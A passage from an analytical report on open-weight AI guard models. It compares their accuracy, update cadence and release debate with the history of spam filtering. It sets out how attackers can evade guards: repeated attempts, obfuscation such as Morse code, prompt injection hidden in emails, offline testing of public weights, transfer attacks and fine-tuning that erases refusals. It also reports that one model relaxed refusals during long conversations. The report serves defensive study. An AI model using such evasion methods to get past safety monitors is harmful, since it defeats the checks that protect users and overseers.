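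Several newer guards take a policy that the service writes. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, a service gives Shieldstral the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. The model produces one number for "yes" and one for "no", and the software converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

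If the numbers are 2 and 0, for example, the score is 0.88. The service chooses the threshold, as an administrator does with a spam filter. To teach the model to follow the exact wording of a policy, Mistral had a language model rewrite safe texts so that they broke one policy but not a very similar one.

*Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes an even smaller guard that scores a message under several categories at once. The guard is fast enough for live chat, where a model that takes seconds to write an answer would be too slow.

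### How often do they change?

Llama Guard 4 appeared on Hugging Face on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. In March 2026, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still listed it as the company's latest safeguard model. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) introduced Google's image guard. In August 2026, Google still listed only that model and the original ShieldGemma, a text guard built on the older Gemma 2.

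IBM has released new versions more often. LLM Reference's *Granite Guardian Models by IBM Research*, a third-party catalogue, lists five rounds of releases between October 2024 and April 2026, though the gap between them grew from two months to eight. Even two months is far longer than the five minutes between Proofpoint's updates to its spam rules. A service can retrain its own copy of a guard between releases, but one that relies on the developer's updates may run the same weights for a year or more.

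New versions also don't always catch more harmful content. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* presents Granite Guardian 4.1 as a direct replacement for version 3.3, with additional definitions of risk. But Ollama, which distributes open models, lists the new version's score on unfamiliar safety data as 0.79, slightly down from 0.81 for version 3.3. The new version was much better at checking whether a reply had followed several instructions at once.

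Meta and its competitors disagree about whether Llama Guard 4 is at least as good as Llama Guard 3. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reports that the newer model matches or exceeds the older one overall. In a comparison across languages in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 4 averaged 63.3 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 averaged 75.2. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) also ranks the newer model below the older one. Both comparisons come from developers of competing guards, who may have chosen tests that suited their own products but had no obvious reason to favour one Meta model over the other.

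### Who uses them?

Alibaba Cloud's guardrail service is the clearest example of a live service built on a public guard. Alibaba's AI team, Qwen (2025), released Qwen3Guard on 23 September 2025, and the Chinese version of the announcement says that the guardrail service runs on it. Meta has built Llama Guard 4 into a moderation service for developers. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues report that Meta also uses LlamaFirewall, its open-source security software for AI agents, in its own products.

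It isn't clear whether these live services use exactly the same weights and settings as the public versions. An attacker's copy is most useful if they do.

Download counts give only a rough idea of use. Meta's page on Hugging Face showed 76,428 downloads of Llama Guard 4 in one month, and IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reported nearly 36,000 for three Granite Guardian models. A single download could come from a company that screens millions of messages or from an attacker. Some users don't download the models at all. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a system that stops coding assistants from leaking confidential data, used gpt-oss-safeguard through Amazon's cloud service.

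### How gpt-oss-safeguard works

A service that uses gpt-oss-safeguard puts its policy in the system message, where developers give a language model its standing instructions, and the content to classify in the user message. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict, which can be a 0 or 1, the number of the broken rule, or a short justification. The service can also set how much the model reasons.

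OpenAI first developed this approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. The company gave a model policies and content to label, and rewarded it for matching the judgments of human experts. A traditional classifier has to infer the rules from examples that people have labelled under the policy, without being given the policy itself.

When OpenAI launches a new model, it often gives Safety Reasoner strict policies at first and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

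ROOST, a non-profit that develops open safety tools, worked with OpenAI on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes it as a moderation model "currently used in some of the most consequential products". That is misleading, because gpt-oss-safeguard is related to OpenAI's own guard, Safety Reasoner, but is not a copy of it. OpenAI tested the two as separate models and got different results.

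### How accurate is it?

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares both sizes with Safety Reasoner, the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking, and the gpt-oss models from which OpenAI made the guards:

| Model | Every policy right | OpenAI's 2022 moderation data (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
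| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (closed) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking (closed) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

ToxicChat is a public collection of messages that people sent to a chatbot. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged items that really break the policy, with recall $R$, the share of violations that the model flags:

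$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The first column understates how accurately the model judges a single policy, because OpenAI gave it several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right about all of them. If its errors were independent, a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the real number of policies, but it advises services to experiment with how many they include, because accuracy drops slightly as more are added.

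The extra training helped, since both guards did better than the original gpt-oss models on every test. But OpenAI warns that the written reasoning can contain invented material and may not reflect the policy the service supplied. A reviewer can use the reasoning to look for a misread rule, but can't assume it accurately explains the verdict.

OpenAI also says that its guard costs more than a dedicated classifier and is probably less accurate. Both limitations apply even when nobody is trying to fool the guard.

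### Did OpenAI test deliberate evasion?

OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard includes tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content it should refuse to produce. But these tests treat the guard as a chatbot, a use that OpenAI advises against. The larger model avoided unsafe replies in 98% to 99% of cases and the smaller one in 92% to 96%. Those figures don't measure how often either model correctly classifies a disguised request, and the report contains no test of whether someone can deliberately get harmful content past the guard.

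OpenAI argues that jailbreak resistance matters less for these models because it recommends them only for internal use. That is reasonable for jailbreaks of the guard itself, since users don't chat with it. But the guard still classifies text from outsiders, some of whom want it to make a mistake.

In a more relevant group of tests, OpenAI checked whether the models kept following the system message when a user message conflicted with it. On one of these tests, the smaller guard passed 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the original gpt-oss-20b. The larger guard passed 73%, compared with 78% for its original. OpenAI found that the guards tended to do worse on such tests and said more research was needed to explain why.

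These were also tests of chatbot use, so they don't give an evasion rate. They are still concerning because a service that follows OpenAI's guide puts its policy in the system message and untrusted content in the user message.

Meta is more direct about the risk but doesn't measure it either. It warns that adversarial attacks could bypass Llama Guard 4 or alter its intended use, and it refers developers to a separate model for detecting attacks.

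### How well do guards handle unfamiliar material?

Guard models miss many violations even on their developers' own tests. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of violations in English replies and wrongly flagged 11% of acceptable ones. In seven other languages, it caught 43% and wrongly flagged 3%.

Guard models can be much less accurate on new prompts than on public ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts. The largest Qwen3Guard model had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of the 145 that were new for the study.

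Young suggests that developers may have trained their guards on the public prompts, which would make the guards look better than they are. That is plausible, but the new prompts may also have been harder, since many were less openly harmful than the public ones. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. The small sample is less of a problem, because the margin of error is about 8 percentage points and the drop was 57.

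The new prompts also provide little evidence about false positives. A guard should have blocked 135 of the 145 and allowed only 10, so one that blocked everything would have scored 93%.

Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, at 6.5 points, but it was also one of two guards that sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. A guard can have a small drop because it does well on both sets or badly on both, so a small drop isn't enough reason to choose it.

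*SafePro* (2026) covers another kind of unfamiliar material, unsafe instructions to AI agents that do professional work. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model detected only 50.5% of them, even with a policy the researchers had written to match the benchmark's definition of unsafe. Qwen3Guard, which had to rely on its built-in categories, detected 10.9%. The written policy probably explains part of the difference.

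### Do closed models do better?

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 general-purpose language models and 5 guard models, some closed and some open, on 1,000 conversations. The models had to identify every rule that a conversation broke, under written policies that averaged about 21 rules each.

The benchmark has three levels. In the first, a model can judge each rule separately. In the second, some rules create exceptions to others or add requirements in certain circumstances. For the third, the researchers rewrote the policies around invented concepts so that a model couldn't rely on what it had already learned about safety.

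The best model, OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set of rules in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third. This standard is strict, since a model that finds four of five broken rules fails. A service that only checks whether a conversation is acceptable would see fewer errors. But the results show that even a leading closed model can't reliably apply a complicated policy.

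OpenAI's own tests suggest that its closed guard model, Safety Reasoner, has a modest advantage. It beat the larger public model by about six percentage points on the test with several policies and by two on ToxicChat, but did not beat it on the 2022 data.

These comparisons measure accuracy on a fixed set of items, but not how much effort it would take to evade a closed guard compared with a public one. Lowd and Meek measured evasion effort for spam filters by counting words and queries. White-box testing has generally shown that having a model's weights makes it easier to find inputs the model gets wrong.

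### The argument over release

A week after OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, *OpenAI’s new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) quoted David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, as saying that releasing the models "can help attackers as well as defenders". He expected it to become easier to develop ways round these classifiers and similar safeguards.

Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected "some kind of short-term pain" but stronger defences in the long term, because more people could study how they work. He also thought OpenAI probably considered the risk to its own products low, since it has other safeguards and people who constantly test them. Small companies that couldn't train their own guard would benefit too.

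Krueger and Mavroudis could both be right. The long-term benefit depends on developers fixing the flaws people find and on services installing the fixes. SpamAssassin's developers reduced its exploitable negative scores within months. Meta invites people to report weaknesses in Llama Guard and says it will consider improvements for future versions, but almost a year after April 2025 it was still offering that month's model as its latest.

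Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued that determined attackers will succeed anyway. He and his colleagues had accidentally found a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards around 95% of the time. He still thought public guards were worth having because they help developers stop less determined people.

If Trager's figure is right, keeping safeguards private hasn't protected the major developers very well, just as secrecy didn't protect AOL's fingerprints. But someone who finds a way past a popular guard could share or sell it, and less determined people could then use it. Most spammers likewise used spamware that others had written.

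ROOST bases its case mainly on access. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, said that organisations deserve to "freely study, modify and use critical safety technologies". ROOST also argues that closed systems concentrate risk, and it values that nobody can withdraw a released model. A company that builds its moderation on gpt-oss-safeguard can keep using it even if OpenAI discontinues it, but OpenAI also can't recall a version that turns out to have a serious flaw.

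As OpenAI's partner in the release, ROOST had an interest in presenting it favourably. Its argument is also compatible with Krueger's, because a small company may be much safer with a public guard than with none, even if an attacker can study that guard in advance.

Nolan also quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who worried that the whole industry might adopt OpenAI's idea of safety. This is less of a problem with gpt-oss-safeguard than with a guard that has fixed categories, because services that use it write their own rules, but OpenAI's training still affects how the model interprets those rules.

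### Publishing results instead of weights

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse, with restricted access. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that the classifier is free but organisations have to apply for it. OpenAI approves only those that can review the flagged images and report them to the US centre for missing and exploited children. ROOST attributes this condition to the sensitivity of the material.

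OpenAI published detailed accuracy figures. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images that the test data labelled as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Developers of similar classifiers don't publish such figures, so nobody outside those companies can tell whether their classifiers do better or worse.

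Publishing the figures exposed a serious weakness without giving everyone the classifier. But outsiders have to trust OpenAI's measurements and can't look for problems it didn't measure. A researcher such as Young can run new tests on a public guard without asking the developer.

### Has anyone used a public guard to attack a live service?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an attacker using a downloaded guard model to prepare an attack on a live service. The experts in Nolan's article discuss the possibility but give no example. The closest case is probably the attack that Nasr and colleagues developed with the public version of Magika and used against Gmail. But they had Google's permission for this research, and Magika identifies file types rather than harmful content.

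The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tested attacks offline against an open guard model, because services can't see such tests. SpamAssassin had been public for at least seven years when Stone-Gross and colleagues found copies of it on the Cutwail botnet's servers, which they could examine only because they had obtained them.

Attackers may also have had little need for a copy of the guard. If Trager is right that people can easily get past existing safeguards, many attackers can succeed without knowing which guard a service uses.

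## Where does the comparison with spam fail?

The spam record suggests that a public classifier can stay useful if its operators keep updating it and rely on evidence that outsiders can't see. But spammers have to deliver thousands of messages and persuade readers, while someone attacking a guard model may not have to do either. Both differences make a public guard model riskier than a public spam filter. Other differences help the defender. For example, an AI service can see a whole conversation, and its main model may refuse a dangerous request that the guard model missed.

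### One success may be enough

A filter that stops 99% of spam leaves the spammer with 1% of the volume, which may earn too little to cover the costs.

Someone who wants dangerous instructions may need only one good answer and can keep trying. If a guard stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets through is

$$1-0.99^n$$

If a guard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who needs only one success has a 50% chance of getting through within 69 attempts and a 95% chance within 299. A guard that stops 99.9% of attempts raises the first number to 693. The same improvement in a spam filter would remove 90% of a spammer's income, but this attacker only needs ten times as many attempts, which a program can make quickly if nobody stops it.

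The figure of 69 is correct if every attempt has the same 1% chance of success, whatever happened before. Suppose instead that a tenth of harmful requests each have a 10% chance per attempt and the rest can never get through. The guard still stops 99% of attempts on average, but after 69 attempts only about 10% of the requests have succeeded, and almost no more will succeed with further attempts.

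*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines this effect on maths problems and on prompts meant to make a model misbehave. For each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as in the formula above. The average failure rate across problems could fall much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because attempts at a few very hard problems kept failing. Even so, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that attacks that often fail on a single try can approach 100% success with enough repetition.

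Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for repeated attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The results below are for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, with and without probes, which check incoming material for hidden instructions. The third column shows what we would expect if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success.

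| Attacker and safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios predicted to fail | Scenarios that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacker, no probes | 2.68% | 40 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Original attacker, probes | 0.39% | 22 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, no probes | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, probes | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The simple formula overestimated the original attacker's success. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, in tests where it used a computer through a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, that figure would have passed 99% by the 24th.

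But the last two rows of the table show why a defender can't rely on this. The probes cut the stronger attacker's successes by four-fifths, which would badly hurt a spammer, yet the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive, because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios and real attackers rarely get 200 unnoticed attempts. Someone with a copy of a public guard can make that many attempts offline, though only against the guard, not the rest of the service.

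An attacker can also learn from each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than if they were independent. The figure of 69 is therefore a rough illustration, and the true number could be much higher or lower.

Getting past a guard once doesn't always cause harm either. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined a publicised bypass of its Fable 5 model and found that the answers either contained only general information that was already public or hadn't come from Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is reasonable to distinguish a bypass from harm. A difficult project may need many answers. If it needs ten, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker should expect to make about 1,000 attempts. If one trick works for every question, though, the other nine answers take almost no extra effort.

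### Where guards face bulk abuse

Some people who attack guards do need many requests to get through. A person who uses a chatbot to write thousands of fake reviews or scam messages is in much the same position as a spammer, and a guard that stops 99% of the requests removes most of the benefit to the attacker.

Prompt injection can also be sent in bulk, like spam. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every AI agent that follows its instructions. The lessons from spam apply best here, because a defender can match near-identical messages and use the first reports to block the rest. But an agent may have access to private files or a company's payments, so even one success in a thousand may be worth a lot to the attacker, which makes the economics closer to business email compromise than to spam that sells pills.

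### A machine can read what a person wouldn't

Spammers could disguise a message only so far before people stopped reading or trusting it. An attacker can send a language model text so heavily disguised that it would have been useless as spam, because people would have ignored it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) include Morse code among the forms of text that some models have decoded and answered, although they say that many current models resist most such tricks.

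This weakens the prediction, drawn from spam, that obfuscation will limit itself. But obfuscation also failed in spam because disguised text looks suspicious, and that reason still applies. Hardly any honest customer writes to a bank's chatbot in Morse code, so the bank can block it without turning away many real customers. Subtler disguises are harder to block, because a service with users around the world has to accept unusual spellings, many languages and computer code.

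Email filters had to reproduce what the reader would see on the screen. A guard has to interpret whatever the main model will interpret, which is difficult if the guard is much smaller. The service can partly compensate by checking the reply as well as the request. But the person asking, unlike a spammer's customers, may accept a strange-looking reply.

### Copying and automation

Many spammers ran pirated software and took months to react to a new SpamAssassin rule. By contrast, someone who finds a weakness in an openly released classifier may be able to share it as text, which others can use without updating a program. It may also work against every service that runs the same weights.

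Some attacks also work on models they weren't developed against. Anthropic took browser attacks that testers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and tried them on newer models. Against Fable 5.1 without safeguards, the attacks succeeded at least once in 10 of 110 test environments. With the company's strongest safeguards on, they succeeded in none. Zingg and colleagues report that attacks developed with access to one model's weights sometimes work on other models, so a public guard could help people attack a private one.

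AI agents can also do the searching. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, a language model acts as the attacker, making up to 400 calls to the model under test and changing its approach when the safeguards block it. This is a defender's tool, but a criminal could build something similar. The Cutwail customers who adjusted their templates until SpamAssassin passed them had to do at least some of the adjusting by hand.

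All of this makes faster attacks more likely, so the long survival of Mason's rule is a poor guide to how long a guard's weaknesses will stay unexploited. Defenders can automate too, and Anthropic trained its classifiers for cyber misuse partly on attacks that its own automated attackers had produced. Zingg and colleagues think attackers may still have the stronger incentive, because finding a flaw now depends mostly on how much computing power someone is willing to use, and the attacker benefits directly. That seems right for a small guard maintained by volunteers, but a large AI company can probably outspend most of its attackers.

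### Accounts instead of domains

Email lets strangers write to each other, so a filter has to judge unknown senders by their servers and domains. A hosted AI service can require users to have accounts, and it often has their payment details. It can also limit its riskiest products to people it has checked. Anthropic, for example, gives only vetted people and organisations direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions.

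Repeated attempts are much harder when a service can close accounts. If the guard blocks 99% of attempts and the service closes an account after five blocks, an attacker has about a 4.9% chance of success per account and needs 14 accounts for an even chance of succeeding once. Free sign-ups, stolen cards and black-market sellers make those accounts easier to get. A strict limit would also close honest customers' accounts. If the guard wrongly blocks one request in 1,000, an honest customer who sends 5,000 requests will collect about five blocks.

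Publishing the guard weakens this defence, because an attacker who tests offline can keep an account with no history of blocked requests.

With prompt injection, the attacker may not have an account, because the instructions are hidden in an email or web page and the account belongs to the victim. AI agents that act for people online raise a related problem, since the recipient needs to know whose agent it is dealing with. Email has had SPF and DKIM for years to verify the sender's domain. For agents, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) describes early proposals for verifiable identities and records of what each agent was allowed to do, but says it is too soon to tell whether they will work at scale.

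### The cost of blocking the wrong thing

A spam filter that blocks a job offer can do more harm than one that lets through a hundred adverts, and the recipient may never find out. When a safety classifier wrongly blocks a question, the person asking usually learns at once and can rephrase it or ask elsewhere. If the classifier exists to prevent a serious harm, missing one request could also be far worse than missing one advert. An AI service can therefore set a stricter threshold on dangerous subjects than an email provider could tolerate.

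When Anthropic's closed safeguards flag a request to Fable 5, an older model usually answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch, but calls the filters quite sensitive and potentially frustrating. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions triggered the switch. Few people would keep an email filter that interfered with one legitimate conversation in twenty, though the switched sessions here include requests that the safeguards were right to flag.

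Switching flagged requests to an older model can make a different kind of attack easier. In the coding tests with the original attacker, the cyber classifier flagged 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response, so the older model answered them. Hidden instructions succeeded in 9.77% of the requests the older model answered, but in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Dangerous requests are also much rarer than spam. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and its guard catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The guard flags 99 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. If half of all email is spam, a filter with the same error rates blocks 99 spam messages for every legitimate one. The service therefore can't treat a single flag as good evidence that a customer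 is malicious, and it has too many flags for people to review them all.

For narrow and severe harms, the lesser harm of a wrong block probably outweighs this problem. For everyday moderation, such as deciding whether a joke is abusive, it probably doesn't, because a miss does less harm and users will soon tire of wrong blocks.

### Can developers repair a guard as they would software?

Zingg and colleagues argue, for four reasons, that a common defense of open-weight models doesn't carry over from open-source software to large language models. The defense is that if anyone can inspect a program, someone will find its flaws and the developers will fix them.

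Publishing a language model's weights lets experts run more tests, but a person can't find a flaw by reading them. Programmers write code so that other people can follow it, and a reviewer can connect a line of code to what the program does. The weights have no such clear connection to the model's behaviour.

**Nobody can confirm where the weights came from.** A user can rebuild some open-source programs and check that the result matches the official version bit for bit. Retraining a large model is very expensive, though. Even an honest repeat will almost certainly produce different weights because training involves randomness, so users have to trust the developer's account.

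**No patch is both cheap and robust.** Most software fixes change a few lines, and established update systems deliver them. Light retraining of a language model may only hide a flaw, and retraining it from scratch after every discovery costs too much. Even full retraining may not be enough, because the model can still produce harmful text that was absent from its training data. Open-weight models also have no standard update system, and a fix may not work on copies that users have altered.

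**The people at risk often can't protect themselves by updating.** A company can protect itself by patching its own server, but a criminal who uses a flawed model to plan an attack on someone else has no reason to install the fix and can keep the old version indefinitely.

Zingg and colleagues conclude that openness currently helps attackers more than defenders, even though developers have learned much of what they know about these flaws from research on open models. They say better tools could change this.

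Their argument is about models that generate text, and the fourth reason mostly doesn't hold for a hosted guard, because the service decides which version runs. Once the service installs a fix, an attacker's old copy becomes a less reliable guide to the guard in use, much as last month's copy of SpamAssassin does. The problem remains for services that don't update. As Bengio and colleagues note, developers of open-weight models can't guarantee that anyone will adopt their fixes, and companies that build on a model inherit its flaws.

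Patching is also less of a problem for a small guard. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. Retraining a guard with 4 billion parameters on 100 million tokens would then take $2.4\times10^{18}$ operations, or about 100 minutes on one AI chip that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second. Training a model with 400 billion parameters from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take 15 million times as much computing. These sizes are invented but realistic enough to show that the computing required doesn't stop a developer from updating a small guard every week.

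The harder work is collecting examples of the attack, labelling them and checking that the new version hasn't started blocking honest users. A guard is easier to check than a chatbot because a program can compare its verdicts with the correct ones, though only for the cases in the test. Bengio and colleagues describe developers and attackers as playing cat and mouse, since developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. Retraining also usually starts from someone else's general-purpose model, so a weakness in that model may remain.

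Because small guards cost little to retrain, they are closer to spam filters than Zingg and colleagues' argument implies. They can be repaired often, but that doesn't make any single repair robust. A guard with 120 billion parameters, like the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, benefits less.

Guards that take a written policy can be fixed in a way that spam administrators would recognise. If the policy omits a type of fraud, the service can add a sentence and use the new version immediately, and anyone can read the change. An edit won't help much if the policy already covers the request but the model doesn't recognise it. The service could tell the guard to reject any text it can't interpret, but this would cause more false positives. The service also has to test any new wording.

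### What the defender can see

A spam filter usually has to judge a message before the recipient acts on it, and can't see how the recipient interprets it. An AI service can monitor the whole exchange. A question that looks innocent alone may look suspicious after the questions before it, and the main model's reply may reveal the purpose of a vague request.

The service can also monitor the main model's internal activity. For cyber misuse, Anthropic uses a probe that does this while Fable 5.1 processes each conversation. The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it. When an agent acts for a user, another classifier can stop a dangerous action before the agent carries it out. An email provider has no equivalent way to stop a customer from sending money to a fraudster.

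Some services also review past requests over longer periods. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* says that Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly to catch abuse spread over many requests. This reduces honest customers' privacy, and some small companies that run a public guard won't have the staff to use such records well.

The main model's refusals may matter most. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on clearly harmful requests without its additional safeguards. The model avoided helping in 94.67% of cases when it had no standing instructions, and in 99.53% with the instructions from Anthropic's chat service. If a guard misses 1% of attempts and the main model would help with 5% of those, one attempt in 2,000 succeeds. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need 1,386 tries for an even chance of success, compared with 69 if the guard were the only defense.

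In practice the improvement will be smaller, because a harmful request that the guard misses will often get past the main model too. Anthropic's reviewers also found that the model sometimes relaxed a refusal during a long conversation. Still, an attacker who has only the guard can't test attacks on a closed main model offline and has to send them to the live service. If the main model is public too, the attacker can test attacks on both models together offline.

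## Which lasting defences can protect a service that uses a public guard model?

Retraining on new attacks has the best evidence for guard models of any defence that lasted against spam. Tracking suspicious accounts probably helps too, though there are few public measurements of how much. Private changes to a public guard and extra layers around it may help less than the spam record suggests, because models that share a base tend to share weaknesses.

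### How fast can a guard learn a new attack?

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a guard with 1.7 billion parameters. Its staff used to handle each new threat by hand, which took from a few days to a couple of weeks, and they could manage three or four a month. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has done most of this work since April 2026. It adapts the guard to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work instead of 40 to 90. In two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

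The system works like this:

1. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless.
3. The system discards mislabelled examples and concentrates on the kind that the current guard gets wrong.
4. It retrains the guard, tests it, and either releases the new version or tries again.

When the threat is a new subject, such as help with gambling, all the harmless examples are about that subject too. Without them, the guard could learn to block any mention of gambling, much as spam filters trained on new spam and old legitimate mail learned to block recent mail.

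The system also searches live traffic for subjects the guard has never seen. It turns each conversation $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$ that represents its meaning, then measures how far it is from the ten most similar training examples, $N(x)$:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{x'\in N(x)}\bigl(1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\bigr)$$

A conversation much like the training data scores close to 0. The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples and groups similar ones together. Staff review a group only when it reaches 30 conversations, so this search finds bulk abuse but not one-off attacks.

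Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, and they built the test sets themselves. Their guard beat larger ones on six new threats, but it had been trained on those threats and most of the other guards hadn't. The result shows that a small guard can learn a new attack quickly, but it doesn't show that the guard will recognise attacks it hasn't been trained on.

Guards seem to be bad at catching unfamiliar attacks. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts but only 12% to 50% of the same prompts under three unfamiliar kinds of attack. After it began training on examples of the attacks, it typically reached its best detection rate within four small updates. The researchers' own guard, which has only 137 million parameters, typically needed two. Lowd and Meek's spam filters also recovered quickly after training on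 an attack.

AdaptiveGuard starts an update automatically when an input looks unfamiliar. This saves time but gives outsiders some influence over what the guard learns, as false reports did at Gmail. Sangfor's human check makes such poisoning harder. Ming and colleagues point out that harmful content in ordinary wording may never look unfamiliar enough to trigger an update.

Training on a new threat can also make a guard worse at catching old ones. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes leaving the existing models unchanged and adding a specialist for each new threat, with a router that sends it the relevant inputs. The service then has more models to run, and a specialist can't catch a threat that the router doesn't send it.

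A new version of a guard model protects only the services that install it, and open models have no standard system for automatic updates. There appear to be no public figures on how quickly services install new guards.

### Does a private copy work as a key?

A service can fine-tune a public guard on its own data and keep the result private. Fine-tuning can make the guard much more accurate. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, it raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 from 70% to 88% on the study's task. The 1-billion-parameter version rose from 45% to 88%, so fine-tuning closed the gap between the two sizes.

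Careless fine-tuning can stop a guard model from refusing harmful prompts. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports that training IBM's Granite Guardian on 2,000 harmless examples of general instructions and answers cut its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 85% to zero. A method that limits how much training changes the parts of the model that separate harmful from harmless text brought the rate back to 75%.

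The test used only 20 harmful prompts and checked for words of refusal, an odd way to test a model that is supposed to output a label. A sensible service would also train its guard on labelled harmful and harmless examples rather than on general instructions. Still, the experiment is a good reason to rerun the old tests after any fine-tuning.

How well a private copy of a public guard model protects a service depends on how many of the original's weaknesses it keeps. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that a public chat model's weaknesses carry over most strongly to fine-tuned versions of that model, and they cite earlier work with a similar result for text classifiers. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied 20 open-weight models and found no highly similar pair with little overlap in the jailbreaks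 that worked against them. For image classifiers, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that attackers did almost as well with the public base model as with the private copy.

None of these studies tested a fine-tuned guard model, but they all suggest that fine-tuning makes a poor key.

Fine-tuning may still expose some attackers. Suppose 80% of the inputs that get past the public guard also get past the private copy (an invented figure). An attacker who needs one success will probably get it on the first try, but one who sends 500 scam requests will be blocked about 100 times, which the service can count.

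A service could also protect itself by keeping its written policy secret. OpenAI tested whether users could make the gpt-oss-safeguard models, when used as chatbots, reveal their system message, which is where a service puts its policy. The larger model passed 99% of these tests and the smaller one 87%. A guard's policy should be easier to protect if the service hides the guard's reasoning, because users then normally see only whether they were blocked.

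Even a well-hidden policy protects a service only weakly, because an attacker can guess most of it. A private threshold protects even less, since it affects only borderline items.

A separate private classifier, built on a different base model, would make decisions that are harder for attackers to predict from a copy of the public guard. Most of the work in building it is labelling the training examples. At 30 seconds each, 20,000 examples would take about 170 hours.

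### When does a second guard help?

A second guard helps when it catches what the first one misses. If two guards miss a share $p_1$ and $p_2$ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

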